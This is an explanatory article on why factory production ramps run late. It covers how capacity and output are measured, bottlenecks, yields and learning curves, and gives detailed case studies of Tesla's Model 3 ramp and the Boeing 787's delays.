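# Late and failed factory ramps, from the Tesla Model 3 to the Boeing 787, and what they imply for AI-run manufacturing

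## How factory capacity is stated and how a ramp is measured

A production ramp is the period in which a new or restarted factory line raises output from its first units to its intended rate. Output during a ramp is usually far below what the machines could in principle make, because parts arrive late, machines stop, workers are still learning their jobs and engineers are still changing the product. A ramp may take months for a car and years for an airliner.

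Before a factory starts ramping up production, companies tell investors, customers or a government how many units it will make and by when. They are often wrong about the date, the number or both, as with Tesla's Model 3 sedan, Boeing's 787 airliner and the F-35 fighter. The size of these errors also matters for some speculative projections of an economy run by advanced AI, in which robots build factories that make more robots. Growth in those projections depends on how soon each new factory reaches full output.

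### Capacity, rate and deliveries

Stated capacity is the output a company says a factory can or will produce, whether or not it has done so. Installed capacity covers only lines whose equipment is supposed to be in place. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), a report to investors, describes a line for Optimus, its humanoid robot, as "designed for 1 million robots a year". The capacity table on the same page has a dash for Optimus and gives its status as "construction", so the 1 million was stated capacity and none of it was installed.

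Tesla publishes this table every quarter. Its automotive lines in the first half of 2026 were:

| Plant and product | First quarter (vehicles a year) | Second quarter (vehicles a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, Model 3 and Model Y | over 550,000 | over 550,000 |
| Shanghai, Model 3 and Model Y | over 950,000 | over 950,000 |
| Berlin, Model Y | over 375,000 | over 375,000 |
| Texas, Model Y | over 250,000 | over 250,000 |
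| Texas, Cybertruck (a pickup) | over 125,000 | over 125,000 |
| Texas, Cybercab (a driverless taxi) | none listed, pilot production | over 125,000, production |
| Nevada, Semi (a freight truck) | none listed, pilot production | none listed, commissioning |

Tesla warns in a note under the capacity table in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that installed capacity is not the current production rate, and that "there may be limitations discovered as production rates approach capacity". It lists regulation, machine uptime, component supply and stoppages for factory upgrades as factors that affect the actual rate. A note under a similar table for battery plants says that the installed figure for lines in "early ramp" includes capacity that Tesla only expects to have.

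Listed capacity is a poor guide to output because the table shows the full figure from the start of the ramp. The Cybercab's listing went from nothing to over 125,000 a year within one quarter, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was telling investors to expect very slow early production.

Even long-established lines run below their listed capacity. The Berlin plant set its own record in the first quarter with just over 61,000 cars, according to the finance chief's remarks in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Four such quarters would make 244,000 cars, or about 65% of the listed 375,000. Across all four plants, Tesla built 442,936 Model 3s and Model Ys in the second quarter. That is at most 83% of a quarter's capacity, because Tesla lists only a minimum for each line. A factory can therefore finish its ramp and never reach its stated capacity, so lateness is better measured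 against a dated promise of output.

A factory's actual output is also measured in two ways. The burst rate is output over a short best period, such as the last week of a quarter, and the sustained rate is average output over at least a full quarter. Companies often announce burst rates, as Tesla did with its weekly Model 3 figures in 2018. Managers can produce a burst by saving up half-finished units, postponing maintenance or adding overtime, none of which they can keep up for long.

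Accepted deliveries are units that customers have taken over, and they can differ considerably from production. Tesla built 408,386 vehicles in the first quarter of 2026 and delivered 358,023, so about 12% of the quarter's output went into stock. *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2026 deliveries slip 2% to 486,532, but beat estimates* (Lambert, 2026) shows that Tesla cleared the excess over the next two quarters by delivering more than it built. Over the nine months, the two totals differ by only 146 vehicles. For cars, deliveries are therefore a fair measure of output over a year but a poor one over a quarter. Handing over cars also takes capacity, and Tesla's first-quarter filing (Tesla, 2026) lists delivery capability among possible bottlenecks. With aircraft and satellites, the gap between production and acceptance can last far longer, because a unit may leave the line unfinished.

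### The S-curve

The weekly output of a new line tends to barely rise at first, then climb steeply, then level off. "It's always a stretched out S-curve", Musk said of products with an entirely new supply chain, on the call that Equibles transcribed. At the start, every part and machine is new and any of them can stop the line, so solving one problem mostly uncovers the next. Later, few problems remain and each fix raises output a lot, until the machines themselves limit it.

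A common way to write such a curve is the logistic function:

$$r(t) = \frac{R}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $r(t)$ is output per week in week $t$, $R$ is the full rate, $t_0$ is the week in which the line reaches half of that rate, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is in the middle. If $R = 5{,}000$, $t_0 = 30$ and $k = 0.15$, the line makes about 240 units in week 10, 910 in week 20, 4,090 in week 40 and 4,760 in week 50. It makes about 6,300 units in its first 20 weeks, compared with 100,000 at the full rate.

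Real ramps have stoppages and drops in output, but even this smooth version shows why early output is weak evidence of the rate a line will eventually reach. A line heading for only 2,000 a week, with its midpoint six weeks earlier, would be making about 220 a week in week 10, so nobody could tell the two lines apart at that stage.

### The slowest step

A factory line is a series of steps, and every unit has to pass through all of them. If step $i$ can handle $c_i$ units a week, the line as a whole can make

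$$Q = \min(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n)$$

Suppose a production line has a target of 5,000 a week and ten steps, of which nine can do 5,000 and one can do 1,000. The line makes only 1,000 a week because the slow step is a bottleneck. The average capacity of the steps is 4,600, so the factory would look 92% ready to a manager walking the floor, even though output is at 20% of the target. Raising the slow step to 3,000 would triple output, while doubling the speed of the other nine would not change it. When engineers fix the bottleneck, it moves to whichever step is now the slowest, which may be only slightly faster.

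The same line can also have one week of output far above the rate it can sustain. If the third step is the slow one, it might turn out 1,000 pieces a week for four weeks while managers let them pile up unfinished. In the fifth week the later steps, which can each handle 5,000 a week, finish the 4,000 waiting pieces and that week's 1,000 new ones. The company can truthfully announce that it made 5,000 units in a week, although it averaged 1,000 a week over the five weeks.

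The bottleneck can be a part as well as a machine on the line. Throughout the first half of 2026, Tesla said that battery packs were limiting its vehicle output worldwide. In October, Lars Moravy, its head of vehicle engineering, said on the results call that its plants had run at record speed but that the slowest process or part still limited actual output (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). When a product has thousands of new parts, the slowest supplier of any of them can also limit output. Musk made this point when he said that production of Optimus will move as fast as the unluckiest of its 10,000 parts.

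Imperfect work lowers output further. The yield of a step is the share of units that come out of it fit for the next one. If nobody repairs the failures, the yields multiply:

$$Y = y_1 \times y_2 \times \dots \times y_n$$

If a line has ten steps and each passes 99% of units, 90% of units are good at the end. That falls to 60% if each step passes 95%, and to 35% if each passes 90%. With a hundred steps at 99% each, only 37% of units get through. This is one reason a new line can produce too few good units even when no single step looks bad.

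The effect of scrap on output also depends on where it occurs. In the ten-step line, scrap at the first two steps wastes only material, because those steps have spare capacity. Scrap after the third step also wastes the scarce bottleneck time already spent on those units. If each of the seven later steps has a yield of 95%, the line delivers about 700 good units a week instead of 1,000. Factories repair many defective units, which saves the units but takes up labour and space. Some of that repair becomes travelled work, meaning unfinished tasks that move down the line with the product for workers to do later and out of order.

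### The learning curve

Workers and engineers get better at building a thing by building it. The usual description is that cost, or labour hours, per unit falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. This is often called Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who described it for aircraft in 1936. If $C_1$ is the cost of the first unit and $s$ the share by which cost falls with each doubling, the cost of unit number $n$ is

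$$C_n = C_1 \, n^{-b}, \qquad b = -\log_2(1 - s)$$

If hours per unit fall 20% with each doubling, $b$ is about 0.32. If the first unit takes 1,000 hours, the second then takes 800, the fourth 640, the hundredth 227 and the thousandth 108.

The formula has no term for calendar time, so a line that stands idle for six months waiting for a part makes no progress along its learning curve. An early delay therefore postpones the improvements that would have come from building. Learning alone also raises output too slowly to produce the steep part of an S-curve. If a fixed workforce works the same hours every week on the 20% curve, its weekly output grows roughly with the square root of time, so output about doubles when the time on the job quadruples. Most of the steep growth has to come from other changes, chiefly removing bottlenecks and adding people and machines.

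### Four measures of a late ramp

Four measures make it possible to set a car next to an airliner:

- Delay to first unit is the time between the promised date of the first unit and its actual date.
- Ramp delay is the time between the date promised for a given rate and the date the factory sustained that rate.
- The shortfall ratio is actual output divided by promised output for the same period.
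- Cumulative output lost is promised output minus actual output, added up from the promised start until the factory sustains the promised rate.

In a hypothetical example, a factory's output follows the S-curve above, with a full rate of 5,000 units a week. The company had promised 20,000 units in the first quarter and 4,500 a week from the second quarter on, and the first unit came out on the promised day.

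| Quarter | Promised | Built | Shortfall ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 20,000 | 2,100 | 0.11 |
| Second | 58,500 | 12,100 | 0.21 |
| Third | 58,500 | 38,100 | 0.65 |
| Fourth | 58,500 | 58,500 | 1.00 |
| Year | 195,500 | 110,800 | 0.57 |

The delay to first unit is zero, the ramp delay is two quarters, and the cumulative output lost is 84,700 units, or about 19 weeks of production at the promised rate. The shortfall ratio ranges from 0.11 to 1.00 depending on the quarter, so it is hard to interpret unless the quarter is stated.

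Delay to first unit is the least reliable of the four measures, since a company can build a first unit largely by hand to meet a deadline. Ramp delay is more reliable, but it can seldom be measured more precisely than to the quarter, because companies report quarterly. It also depends on which target one measures from. Companies revise their targets as a ramp goes wrong, and measuring from the latest revision can make a two-year delay look like a few weeks.

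### Idle capacity and weak demand

All of these measures assume that the company wanted to build more than it did. Output can fall short because of ramp friction, which is everything that keeps installed equipment from producing at its stated capacity during a ramp. But a factory may also be idle because too few people want the product, and the output figures look the same in both cases.

Tesla lists capacity for over 125,000 Cybertrucks a year but does not publish how many it builds. It includes them in a line called "other models", which came to 13,775 vehicles built in the first quarter of 2026, 8,822 in the second and 7,004 in the third (Tesla, 2026). That line probably covers only the Model S, Model X and Cybertruck, the consumer vehicles other than the Model 3 and Y named in Tesla's *Form 10-K* (2025). Lambert also counts the Semi, but the 10-K treats it as a commercial vehicle, and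 Tesla describes its first-quarter total, which includes the "other models", as consumer vehicles. Cybercabs are probably excluded too, because Tesla describes its figures as passenger vehicles sold to customers, and by 苏's account every Cybercab built so far had gone to the company's own fleet.

Musk had said that the last Model S and X would come off the line in early May. The third-quarter figure of 7,004 should therefore be almost all Cybertrucks, and it is in any case an upper limit on how many Cybertrucks Tesla built that quarter. It equals about 22% of a quarter's listed capacity. For all three quarters together, the share is at most 32%, and an unknown number of Model S and X cars raise that percentage.

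Weak demand seems a likelier explanation than battery supply for the Cybertruck's low output, though the published figures aren't enough to be sure. Tesla says that batteries limit its vehicle output, and its order backlog stood at a four-year high in October, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Reports Four-Year High in Passenger-Vehicle Backlog; Cites Battery Limits* (2026). But that backlog covers all its passenger vehicles together. When Tesla explained in July what its extra output of 4680 cells, its own battery design, was for, it named the Cybercab, the Semi and the Model Y but not the Cybertruck. If many buyers had been waiting for Cybertrucks, Tesla would probably have found cells for them.

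The retired Model S and X line is a clearer case. In the third quarter of 2025, Tesla still listed its capacity at 100,000 cars a year, but produced only 11,624 "other models" that quarter. Even if all of them were Model S or X, the line ran at under half its capacity. It had been building the Model S since 2012, so the low output was not due to a ramp. Low output suggests ramp problems only when there is separate evidence that buyers are waiting.

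## Tesla Model 3, 2017–2019

The Model 3 was a sedan with a starting price of $35,000, far below that of Tesla's older Model S and Model X. Nine months after production began, Tesla still held more than 450,000 net reservations for it (Tesla, 2018), so weak demand can't explain the low output of the first year. The ramp was held up in turn at Gigafactory 1 in Nevada, where Tesla made the battery packs and drive units, and in Fremont, California, where it welded, painted and assembled the cars.

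### Promises and results

In February 2017 Tesla planned to build the first Model 3s in July, pass 5,000 a week in the fourth quarter and pass 10,000 a week at some point in 2018, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Model 3 Production On Track For >5,000 Units A Week* (2017). Production began in July as planned. That month Musk said he expected to reach 20,000 cars a month by December, according to DW's *Tesla's Model 3 slowed down* (2018). In an August letter to shareholders, Tesla (2017) said it was "confident" it would build just over 1,500 cars in the third quarter and reach 5,000 a week by the end of the year.

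| Date of promise | Promise | What Tesla built |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2017 | 20,000 cars in December | 2,425 in the whole fourth quarter |
| August 2017 | just over 1,500 cars in the third quarter | 260 |
| August 2017 | 5,000 a week by the end of 2017 | 793 in the last seven working days |
| November 2017 | 5,000 a week by late March 2018 | 9,766 in the whole first quarter |
| January 2018 | 5,000 a week by the end of June | 5,031 in the last seven days of June |
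| February 2018 | 2,500 a week by the end of March | 2,270 in the best week up to mid-April |
| July 2018 | 6,000 a week by late August | 5,300 in the last week of September |
| August 2018 | 50,000 to 55,000 cars in the third quarter | 53,239 |

Korosec reported in *Tesla Model 3 Production Is 84% Lower Than What Elon Musk Promised* (2017) that Tesla built 260 Model 3s in the third quarter, which gives a shortfall ratio of 0.17. Gizmodo Australia reported 2,425 for the fourth quarter. Even if Tesla had built all of those cars in December, the ratio for that month would be only 0.12.

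Tesla twice postponed its target of 5,000 cars a week. At the first delay, Musk told analysts on the *TSLA Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017) that a few months were immaterial for a car with a ten-year life. Two months later, Tesla postponed the target by another quarter. Of the promises in the table, Tesla comfortably met only the August 2018 forecast, which it made when a third of the quarter was already over.

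### Six months late or fifteen

Tesla reached its target in a burst. In a release on July 2, Tesla (2018) reported 5,031 Model 3s in the last seven days of June 2018. That week was 8% of the quarter and produced 18% of the quarter's cars. The quarterly averages rose much more slowly:

| Quarter | Model 3s built | Average per week | Share of 5,000 a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third, 2017 | 260 | 20 | 0.4% |
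| Fourth, 2017 | 2,425 | 180 | 4% |
| First, 2018 | 9,766 | 760 | 15% |
| Second, 2018 | 28,578 | 2,200 | 44% |
| Third, 2018 | 53,239 | 4,050 | 81% |
| Fourth, 2018 | 61,394 | 4,670 | 93% |
| First, 2019 | 62,975 | 4,900 | 98% |
| Second, 2019 | 72,531 | 5,580 | 112% |
| Third, 2019 | 79,837 | 6,070 | 121% |

The second quarter of 2019 was the first in which Tesla averaged more than 5,000 Model 3s a week. The figures for late 2018 come from Fox Business' *Tesla produced record number of cars in 3Q* and The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Greets New Year With Price Cuts, Lower-than-expected Q4 Deliveries* (2019), and those for the first half of 2019 come from a Tesla shareholder letter (2019).

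Tesla's burst week came six months later than it had promised in August 2017, but on time by the schedule it revised in January 2018. If Tesla had kept the August promise, its first full quarter at 5,000 cars a week would have been the first quarter of 2018. It didn't achieve this until five quarters later, so the ramp delay was about 15 months.

The ramp delay is 15 months only if Tesla had to reach the full 5,000 a week it promised. It missed that rate by only 2% in the first quarter of 2019, and if 90% had been enough, it would have got there in the fourth quarter of 2018, a delay of nine months. Weak demand is also harder to rule out by early 2019, because Tesla had worked through part of its backlog and cut prices in January. But it built about 12,000 more Model 3s than it delivered in the first quarter, so it doesn't seem to have been holding production down to match orders.

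Tesla built about 216,000 Model 3s from the start of 2018 until it sustained the promised rate of 5,000 a week. Had it built at that rate throughout, it would have made 325,000. The shortfall was about 109,000 cars, or 22 weeks of production at the promised rate. It would be much larger if measured against Tesla's plan to reach 10,000 a week during 2018.

### The battery module line

A Model 3 battery pack is an aluminium case holding four modules, and each module is a block of battery cells. At 5,000 cars a week, the Nevada factory had to make 20,000 modules a week, or one every 30 seconds around the clock. The automated module line had four zones, and outside suppliers had built key parts of the first two. Tesla (2017) told shareholders in November that the module line was its main production constraint, and that the company had needed to take over those two zones and redesign much of them.

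Musk said on Tesla's November call that zones three and four were in good shape. Zone two was the worst, because a subcontractor had failed to make its machines work together. The subcontractor had told Tesla that the zone was in good shape, and Tesla found out otherwise only shortly before the call. So when Tesla declared itself confident in August, zone two was probably already unfit for the job without Tesla's managers knowing.

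Tesla's engineers rewrote all the software for zone two in four weeks, which Musk estimated at 20 to 30 person-years of work. They also had to redo many of the mechanical and electrical parts, and Musk said that making and installing hardware took much longer than writing code. The line remained the main bottleneck for months afterwards. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Shares Details of Model 3 Production Woes in Q3 Earnings Update* (2017) compared the episode to the ramp of the Model X, which stalled early because of the car's unusual rear doors.

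On the Model S and X lines, Tesla could make up for a bad machine by adding workers. Musk said this was much harder with the Model 3, because the machines formed a tightly integrated system with no provision for people to step in. When a machine broke down permanently, workers did its job by hand, very inefficiently. A highly automated line can therefore lose more output to one bad machine than a manual line loses to one slow worker.

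Modules were one of several bottlenecks. By early November 2017, the drive unit, seat, paint and stamping lines had each exceeded 1,000 units a week in short bursts, while battery pack assembly, body welding and final assembly had reached about 500. Even with a perfect supply of modules, Tesla could have built at most about 500 cars a week, a tenth of its target. To approach 5,000, it also had to fix at least those three slower lines.

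Tesla got past the module bottleneck partly by automating less. It added several semi-automated lines and improved the original ones. By May 2018 it expected to make enough modules for 5,000 cars a week even before it installed a new automated line, which its engineers were building in Germany.

### Lifters, conveyors and the "fluffer bot"

The bottleneck then moved to general assembly in Fremont, where workers and machines add components to a painted body. Tesla had designed its main assembly line, GA3, around hundreds of robotic lifters that brought parts to the cars. In its August letter, Tesla (2018) blamed the bottleneck on how densely it had packed the line and how often the lifters were down.

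So many lifters are a problem because machines' uptimes multiply along a line, just as yields do. If the lifters fail independently and any one failure stops the line, a line with 300 lifters that each work 99.9% of the time runs 74% of the time. If each works 99.5% of the time, the line runs only 22% of the time. A stock of parts beside each station would keep the line running through short failures, but a densely packed line has little room for these stocks.

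Tesla also removed a system of conveyors that carried parts to the line. A jammed conveyor can cut off parts to every station further along, and changing its route means rebuilding equipment. A worker with a cart can go around an obstruction. In its May letter, Tesla said it had gone back to semi-automated or manual work in part of the system for moving materials, two steps of general assembly and portions of the module line.

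The best-known of the replaced robots worked on battery packs. Musk called it the "fluffer bot" in *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018). It used a camera system to pick up fibreglass mats and glue them to the top of the pack, but it often failed to pick up a mat or misplaced it, and the line kept stopping. People did the job far better. Musk then asked whether the car needed the mats. Tesla tested a car with and without them, found no difference in cabin noise, and concluded that they were unnecessary.

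Musk also said Tesla punched a hole in every pack for a front motor, then sealed it with a plate on cars that had only a rear motor. This added a part, a manufacturing step and another thing that could fail. After three weeks of such changes, by Musk's account, the time to make a pack had fallen from seven hours to under 70 minutes. Some of that improvement came from removing unnecessary work.

### How Tesla reached 5,000 a week

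In the last quarter of 2017, Tesla moved some of its Model S and X workers to the Model 3, which it said limited production of the older models to 22,137 cars (Tesla, 2018). It ran module, pack and powertrain production around the clock, seven days a week. It also stopped the line several times to fix bottlenecks. The April 2018 stoppage was the second since February (Sage and Vengattil, 2018, *Tesla says Model 3 production shut down temporarily*). Tesla expected about ten days without production that quarter, giving up output early in the quarter to reach a higher rate by the end.

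The last big step was a second assembly line, GA4, which Tesla built under a tent at Fremont. Its layout was similar to the older Model S and X line, and it didn't depend on the lifters that were holding back GA3. Tesla could build the line quickly because the Model 3 had a simple design.

GA4, the assembly line in the tent, made roughly 20% of the Model 3s built in the last week of June, or about 1,000 cars, and GA3 made the other 4,000 or so. Tesla would almost certainly have missed its deadline without GA4. Tesla built about 5,000 cars a week several more times in July, but it averaged only 4,050 a week over the third quarter. If it built 5,000 a week for half of the quarter, it averaged about 3,100 a week in the other half.

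By autumn 2018, the worst delays were outside the factory. Tesla (2018) said in October that production had stabilised and that its main difficulties were now delivering cars and moving them around the country. Customers volunteered to help hand cars over. Delivery problems recurred on a larger scale in early 2019, when Tesla started shipping the Model 3 to Europe and China. Ten days before the end of the first quarter, the company had delivered only half of that quarter's cars (Tesla, 2019).

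### What the delay cost

Tesla lost $619 million in the third quarter of 2017, its largest quarterly loss until then (Reuters, *Tesla Reports Its Biggest-Ever Quarterly Loss*, 2017). Losses over the next three quarters brought the total to about $2.7 billion in a year (Tesla, 2019). Tesla had already been losing about $330 million a quarter in the first half of 2017, before Model 3 production began, and at that pace it would have lost about $1.3 billion over the year. The remaining $1.4 billion is a rough estimate of what the early ramp cost, although even an on-time ramp would have lost some money at first.

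Much of the loss came from expensive equipment making very few cars. The Model 3 sold for less than it cost to make until the second quarter of 2018, when its gross margin turned slightly positive. By the fourth quarter the margin was over 20%. Tesla's cash fell from $3.5 billion in September 2017 to $2.2 billion in June 2018. In February 2018 Tesla expected to invest slightly more that year than the $3.4 billion it had invested in 2017. It ended up investing $2.1 billion, partly because it decided to get more out of existing lines instead of duplicating them.

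The 109,000 missing cars would have brought in over $5 billion at the average price of about $50,000 that Tesla reported in 2019. Most of that revenue was probably delayed rather than lost, because many buyers kept their reservations.

Tesla's shareholder letters don't report how many cars needed repair after assembly, but labour hours give some idea of how much extra work the burst required. Tesla reported that hours per Model 3 fell by about 65% in the second half of 2018, so a car built in the middle of the year took nearly three times as much labour as one built at the end. Cumulative production roughly quadrupled over that time, which on a 20% learning curve would reduce hours by 35% to 40%. The rest of the drop probably came from the factory being in better condition, with less repair work, fewer temporary manual jobs and less time spent waiting for parts.

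Tesla also rebuilt two zones of the module line and needed specialists on hand day and night to keep some of its robots running. Musk said that keeping specialists on hand for the fluffer bot cost far more than paying people to place the mats.

The ramp was hard on staff too. Musk said that engineers were working seven days a week and that he had helped diagnose a robot calibration problem in Nevada at two on a Sunday morning. Workers at Fremont had to use vacation days or stay home during the April stoppage, according to a BuzzFeed report cited by Sage and Vengattil. In the same quarter as the burst, Tesla cut its workforce and recorded $103 million in restructuring costs. It called the twelve months to July 2018 some of the most difficult in its history.

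### Too much automation, or too early

In April 2018 Musk admitted that Tesla had relied too heavily on robots and that this had contributed to months of "production hell" (Korosec, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*, 2018). The simplest reading is that automation itself had failed, and Tesla's tent line is good evidence for this. By August 2018 this hastily built conventional line was matching GA3 on quality and cost, so the lifters had brought delay and no obvious benefit.

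Automating general assembly could also have saved only a little money. Tesla put the cost of general assembly, excluding components, at about 3% of the cost of a Model 3. Halving it would have saved 1.5%, far less than the cost of holding up the rest of the factory.

But most of the factory stayed automated, and most of the automation worked. Stamping, body welding, painting, powertrain and battery pack assembly were still highly automated when Tesla passed 5,000 cars a week. In May 2018 Musk said that the almost entirely automated body shop could handle over 3,000 cars a week, and that the fully automated zone four of the module line had sustained the same rate. If robots had been the basic problem, those areas should have had trouble too.

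The other reading, that Tesla installed automation before it understood the process, fits the details better. Tesla automated the placement of a mat without checking that the car needed it, and it took a supplier's word about zone two. Problems like these are cheaper to find before the machines are on the factory floor, as an outside commentator pointed out in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Hitch in Nevada gigafactory slows Tesla Model 3 production*. Musk made a similar argument in May 2018, when he called for spending more time on design decisions before committing money to equipment.

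If Tesla's only mistake was automating too early, a second attempt at the same task should have gone better, and there is some evidence that it did. Musk said in November 2017 that Tesla's new design for the first two zones would make one line as productive as the three existing ones combined. By 2019 Tesla attributed a sharp rise in output of its home and grid batteries to a new module line from its German automation subsidiary and a better supply of cells. But those batteries are different products from the Model 3 pack, and Tesla never tried the original GA3 design again. It chose a simpler layout for its next plant, in Shanghai.

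Installing automation too early therefore seems to explain most of the delay, but not all of it. The robots of 2018 were poorly suited to handling soft, floppy parts, however well Tesla understood the process. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from Tesla, which had promoted automation to investors as a lasting advantage and had good reason to call its retreat temporary. Its description of the mistake, "too much automation too quickly", could mean either that it automated too early or that it automated tasks unsuited to robots.

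### The 10,000-a-week goal and output at Fremont

In August 2017 Tesla planned to build 10,000 Model 3s a week at some point in 2018. That November it said it had always intended to add the capacity for 10,000 only after reaching 5,000. In August 2018 it moved the goal to 2019. In January 2019 it split the goal between two factories, with 7,000 a week at Fremont and 3,000 at its new plant in Shanghai. By July 2019 it was aiming for 10,000 vehicles a week of all models by the end of the year, a much easier target because it included the Model S and X.

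Tesla built 96,155 vehicles of all models in the third quarter of 2019, or about 7,300 a week (Tesla, 2019). In the third quarter of 2020 it built 145,036, or about 11,000 a week (Tesla, 2020). Of these, 128,044 were Model 3s and Model Ys, a newer sport utility vehicle based on the Model 3. That is about 9,700 a week even with both models and both factories counted, so Tesla was still short of its original goal of 10,000 Model 3s a week almost two years after the end of 2018.

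Fremont made steady progress but stayed below its targets. In January 2019 Tesla said that every part of the Model 3 process had run for 24 hours at a rate of 7,000 cars a week. Output averaged 4,900 a week that quarter and 6,070 a week, or about 320,000 a year, in the third quarter, the last before Shanghai began building cars. In August 2017 Tesla had said that its dense, automated lines at Fremont would set it up to build more than 500,000 Model 3s a year. The plant's listed capacity in 2026 is over 550,000 a year, but that covers the Model 3 and Model Y together.

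## Boeing 787, 2004–2026

The Boeing 787 is a long-haul airliner that seats about 250 to 340 passengers. Carbon-fibre composites make up roughly half its weight, while earlier Boeing airliners were mostly aluminium. Boeing launched it in April 2004 with an order for 50 from All Nippon Airways, and had more than 800 orders by the end of 2007. As with the Model 3, weak demand can't explain the low early output.

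Boeing has had to ramp up 787 production twice. In the first ramp, it was more than four years late in reaching ten aircraft a month. The second ramp followed the discovery of defects in 2020 and a long halt to deliveries. Boeing began it with trained suppliers, finished tooling and a decade of experience, yet in October 2026 it was building eight aircraft a month, fewer than in 2014.

### A plan to assemble an airliner in three days

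Tesla's worst bottlenecks in 2017 and 2018 were inside its own factories, whereas Boeing's plan for the 787 moved most of the work to other companies. On earlier airliners, Boeing had done most of the detailed design and sent its suppliers drawings of the parts to make. For the 787, about 50 main partners designed and built their own portions of the aircraft and chose many of their own suppliers.

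The partners that built the large sections also had to install wiring, pipes and ducts in them before shipping. Workers at Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington, would then only have to join a few nearly finished pieces. Boeing aimed to do this in three days, compared with several weeks for older models.

| Section | Original builder | Place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nose | Spirit AeroSystems | Kansas |
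| Forward fuselage | Kawasaki Heavy Industries | Japan |
| Wings | Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Japan |
| Centre wing box, which joins the wings | Fuji Heavy Industries | Japan |
| Centre fuselage and horizontal stabiliser | Alenia, now part of Leonardo | Italy |
| Rear fuselage | Vought | South Carolina |
| Joining of the centre fuselage | Global Aeronautica, owned by Vought and Alenia | South Carolina |
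| Tail fin | Boeing | Washington |

Partners paid for much of their own development work and tooling, and expected to earn the money back as Boeing sold aircraft. Christopher Tang and Joshua Zimmerman wrote in a 2009 case study of the 787's supply chain that Boeing hoped to cut development time from six years to four and development cost from $10 billion to $6 billion. Partners had little reason to finish early, because they would still have to wait for the slowest partner before Boeing could deliver an aircraft.

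Airbus had used pre-assembly for decades, flying equipped sections between its own plants. But Boeing's partners had to do it with a new material on a new aircraft, and several had never designed a section this large. Boeing also relied on them to manage a second layer of suppliers that it didn't deal with directly. L. J. Hart-Smith, a Boeing engineer, had warned in a 2001 paper, *Out-Sourced Profits*, that a manufacturer can't perform better than its least capable supplier and has to spend money helping its suppliers do the work.

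### Empty sections and missing fasteners

Boeing rolled out the first 787 on July 8, 2007 (7/8/07). The aircraft was largely a shell. Its sections had arrived in Everett without most of their systems and with tens of thousands of parts missing, and temporary fasteners held much of the structure together.

Permanent fasteners were scarce. An airliner needs huge numbers of them, many made of titanium to tight specifications, and only a few companies could supply them. Those companies had cut capacity when aircraft orders fell after 2001 and couldn't expand fast enough when orders recovered. Mechanics used temporary fasteners to keep joining the structure, and later had to find, remove and replace them. Some of this work damaged the structure or required removing parts that other mechanics had already installed.

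All of this was travelled work. A mechanic at a partner's plant can work in an open fuselage section with the right tools and instructions. Once Boeing has joined the sections, another mechanic has to do the same job in a cramped space, often with incomplete records of what the partner finished. The work also interferes with the jobs planned for the final assembly line.

A simple model shows why this hurt the 787 so much. Let $F$ be the planned hours of final assembly per aircraft, $P$ the planned hours at the partners, $f$ the share of the partners' work that arrives undone, and $m$ the number of times longer a job takes when someone does it late. With a fixed workforce, output as a share of the plan is

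$$\frac{Q}{Q_0} = \frac{F}{F + m f P}$$

In a hypothetical example, an aircraft needs 60,000 hours of work, and partners leave a fifth of their share for final assembly to finish, where it takes twice as long. If the partners and final assembly are each staffed for half the hours, output falls to 71% of the plan. If final assembly is staffed for only 10,000 hours, output falls to 33%. The smaller final assembly plant is much cheaper to run when sections arrive complete, but it has very few people to absorb unfinished work. Boeing had chosen this kind of plant for the 787.

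At first Boeing accepted incomplete sections to protect the date of the first flight. Refusing them would have stopped the line in Everett, but it would have kept the unfinished work in the factories best equipped to do it. By 2010 Boeing had changed its approach and several times told partners to stop shipping for a few weeks so that they could catch up.

Some of the delay had other causes. Boeing's machinists went on strike for about eight weeks in autumn 2008. That November, Boeing found that workers had installed a few per cent of the fasteners wrongly on the first aircraft, partly because Boeing's instructions were hard to follow. In May 2009 a ground test showed that the joint between the wings and the body was weaker than computer models had predicted. Mitsubishi and Fuji each made the parts on one side of the joint, but the error was in the design and would have been serious whoever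 built it. Reinforcing the joint delayed the first flight by about six months.

### Boeing buys some of its suppliers

The weakest part of the supply chain was in North Charleston, South Carolina, where Vought made the rear fuselage and Global Aeronautica, a joint venture between Vought and Alenia, joined the centre sections. Vought didn't have the money to fix its problems. Boeing bought Vought's half of the joint venture in 2008, the rear-fuselage plant in July 2009, and Alenia's half of the joint venture that December. For the plant, it paid $580 million in cash and released Vought from repaying about $420 million in advances. Boeing then built a second final assembly line on the same site, which delivered its first aircraft in October 2012.

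In December 2025, Boeing bought a third original partner, Spirit, which makes the 787's nose. The main reason, though, was quality problems with Spirit's 737 fuselages.

Mitsubishi, Kawasaki, Fuji, Alenia and Spirit were all still building their sections when Boeing reached ten aircraft a month in 2014 and 14 in 2019, so partners could build complete sections at a high rate once they had learned how. The plan probably erred more in assuming that they could do it from the first aircraft, and in leaving so little slack in Everett in case they couldn't, than in outsourcing the work. Charleston fits the view that taking work back fixed the problem, but Boeing made the ownership changes while it was sending its own engineers to many partners, so the effect of ownership alone is hard to isolate.

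### Seven new dates for the first delivery

Boeing originally planned to fly the 787 around the end of August 2007 and deliver the first one in May 2008. It changed the delivery date seven times.

| Date of announcement | First flight | First delivery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original plan | around the end of August 2007 | May 2008 |
| October 2007 | by the end of March 2008 | late November or December 2008 |
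| January 2008 | by the end of June 2008 | early 2009 |
| April 2008 | fourth quarter of 2008 | third quarter of 2009 |
| December 2008 | second quarter of 2009 | first quarter of 2010 |
| August 2009 | by the end of 2009 | fourth quarter of 2010 |
| August 2010 | already flown | first quarter of 2011 |
| January 2011 | already flown | third quarter of 2011 |
| **What happened** | December 15, 2009 | September 2011 |

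The 787's first flight was over two years late, and its first delivery was 40 months late. In October 2007 Boeing expected to deliver the first aircraft in about 14 months. In August 2009, almost two years later, it still expected to need about 15. Each schedule allowed time for the problems Boeing had already found but hardly any for new ones. The last two schedule changes followed a shortage of suitable engines and an electrical fire on a test flight.

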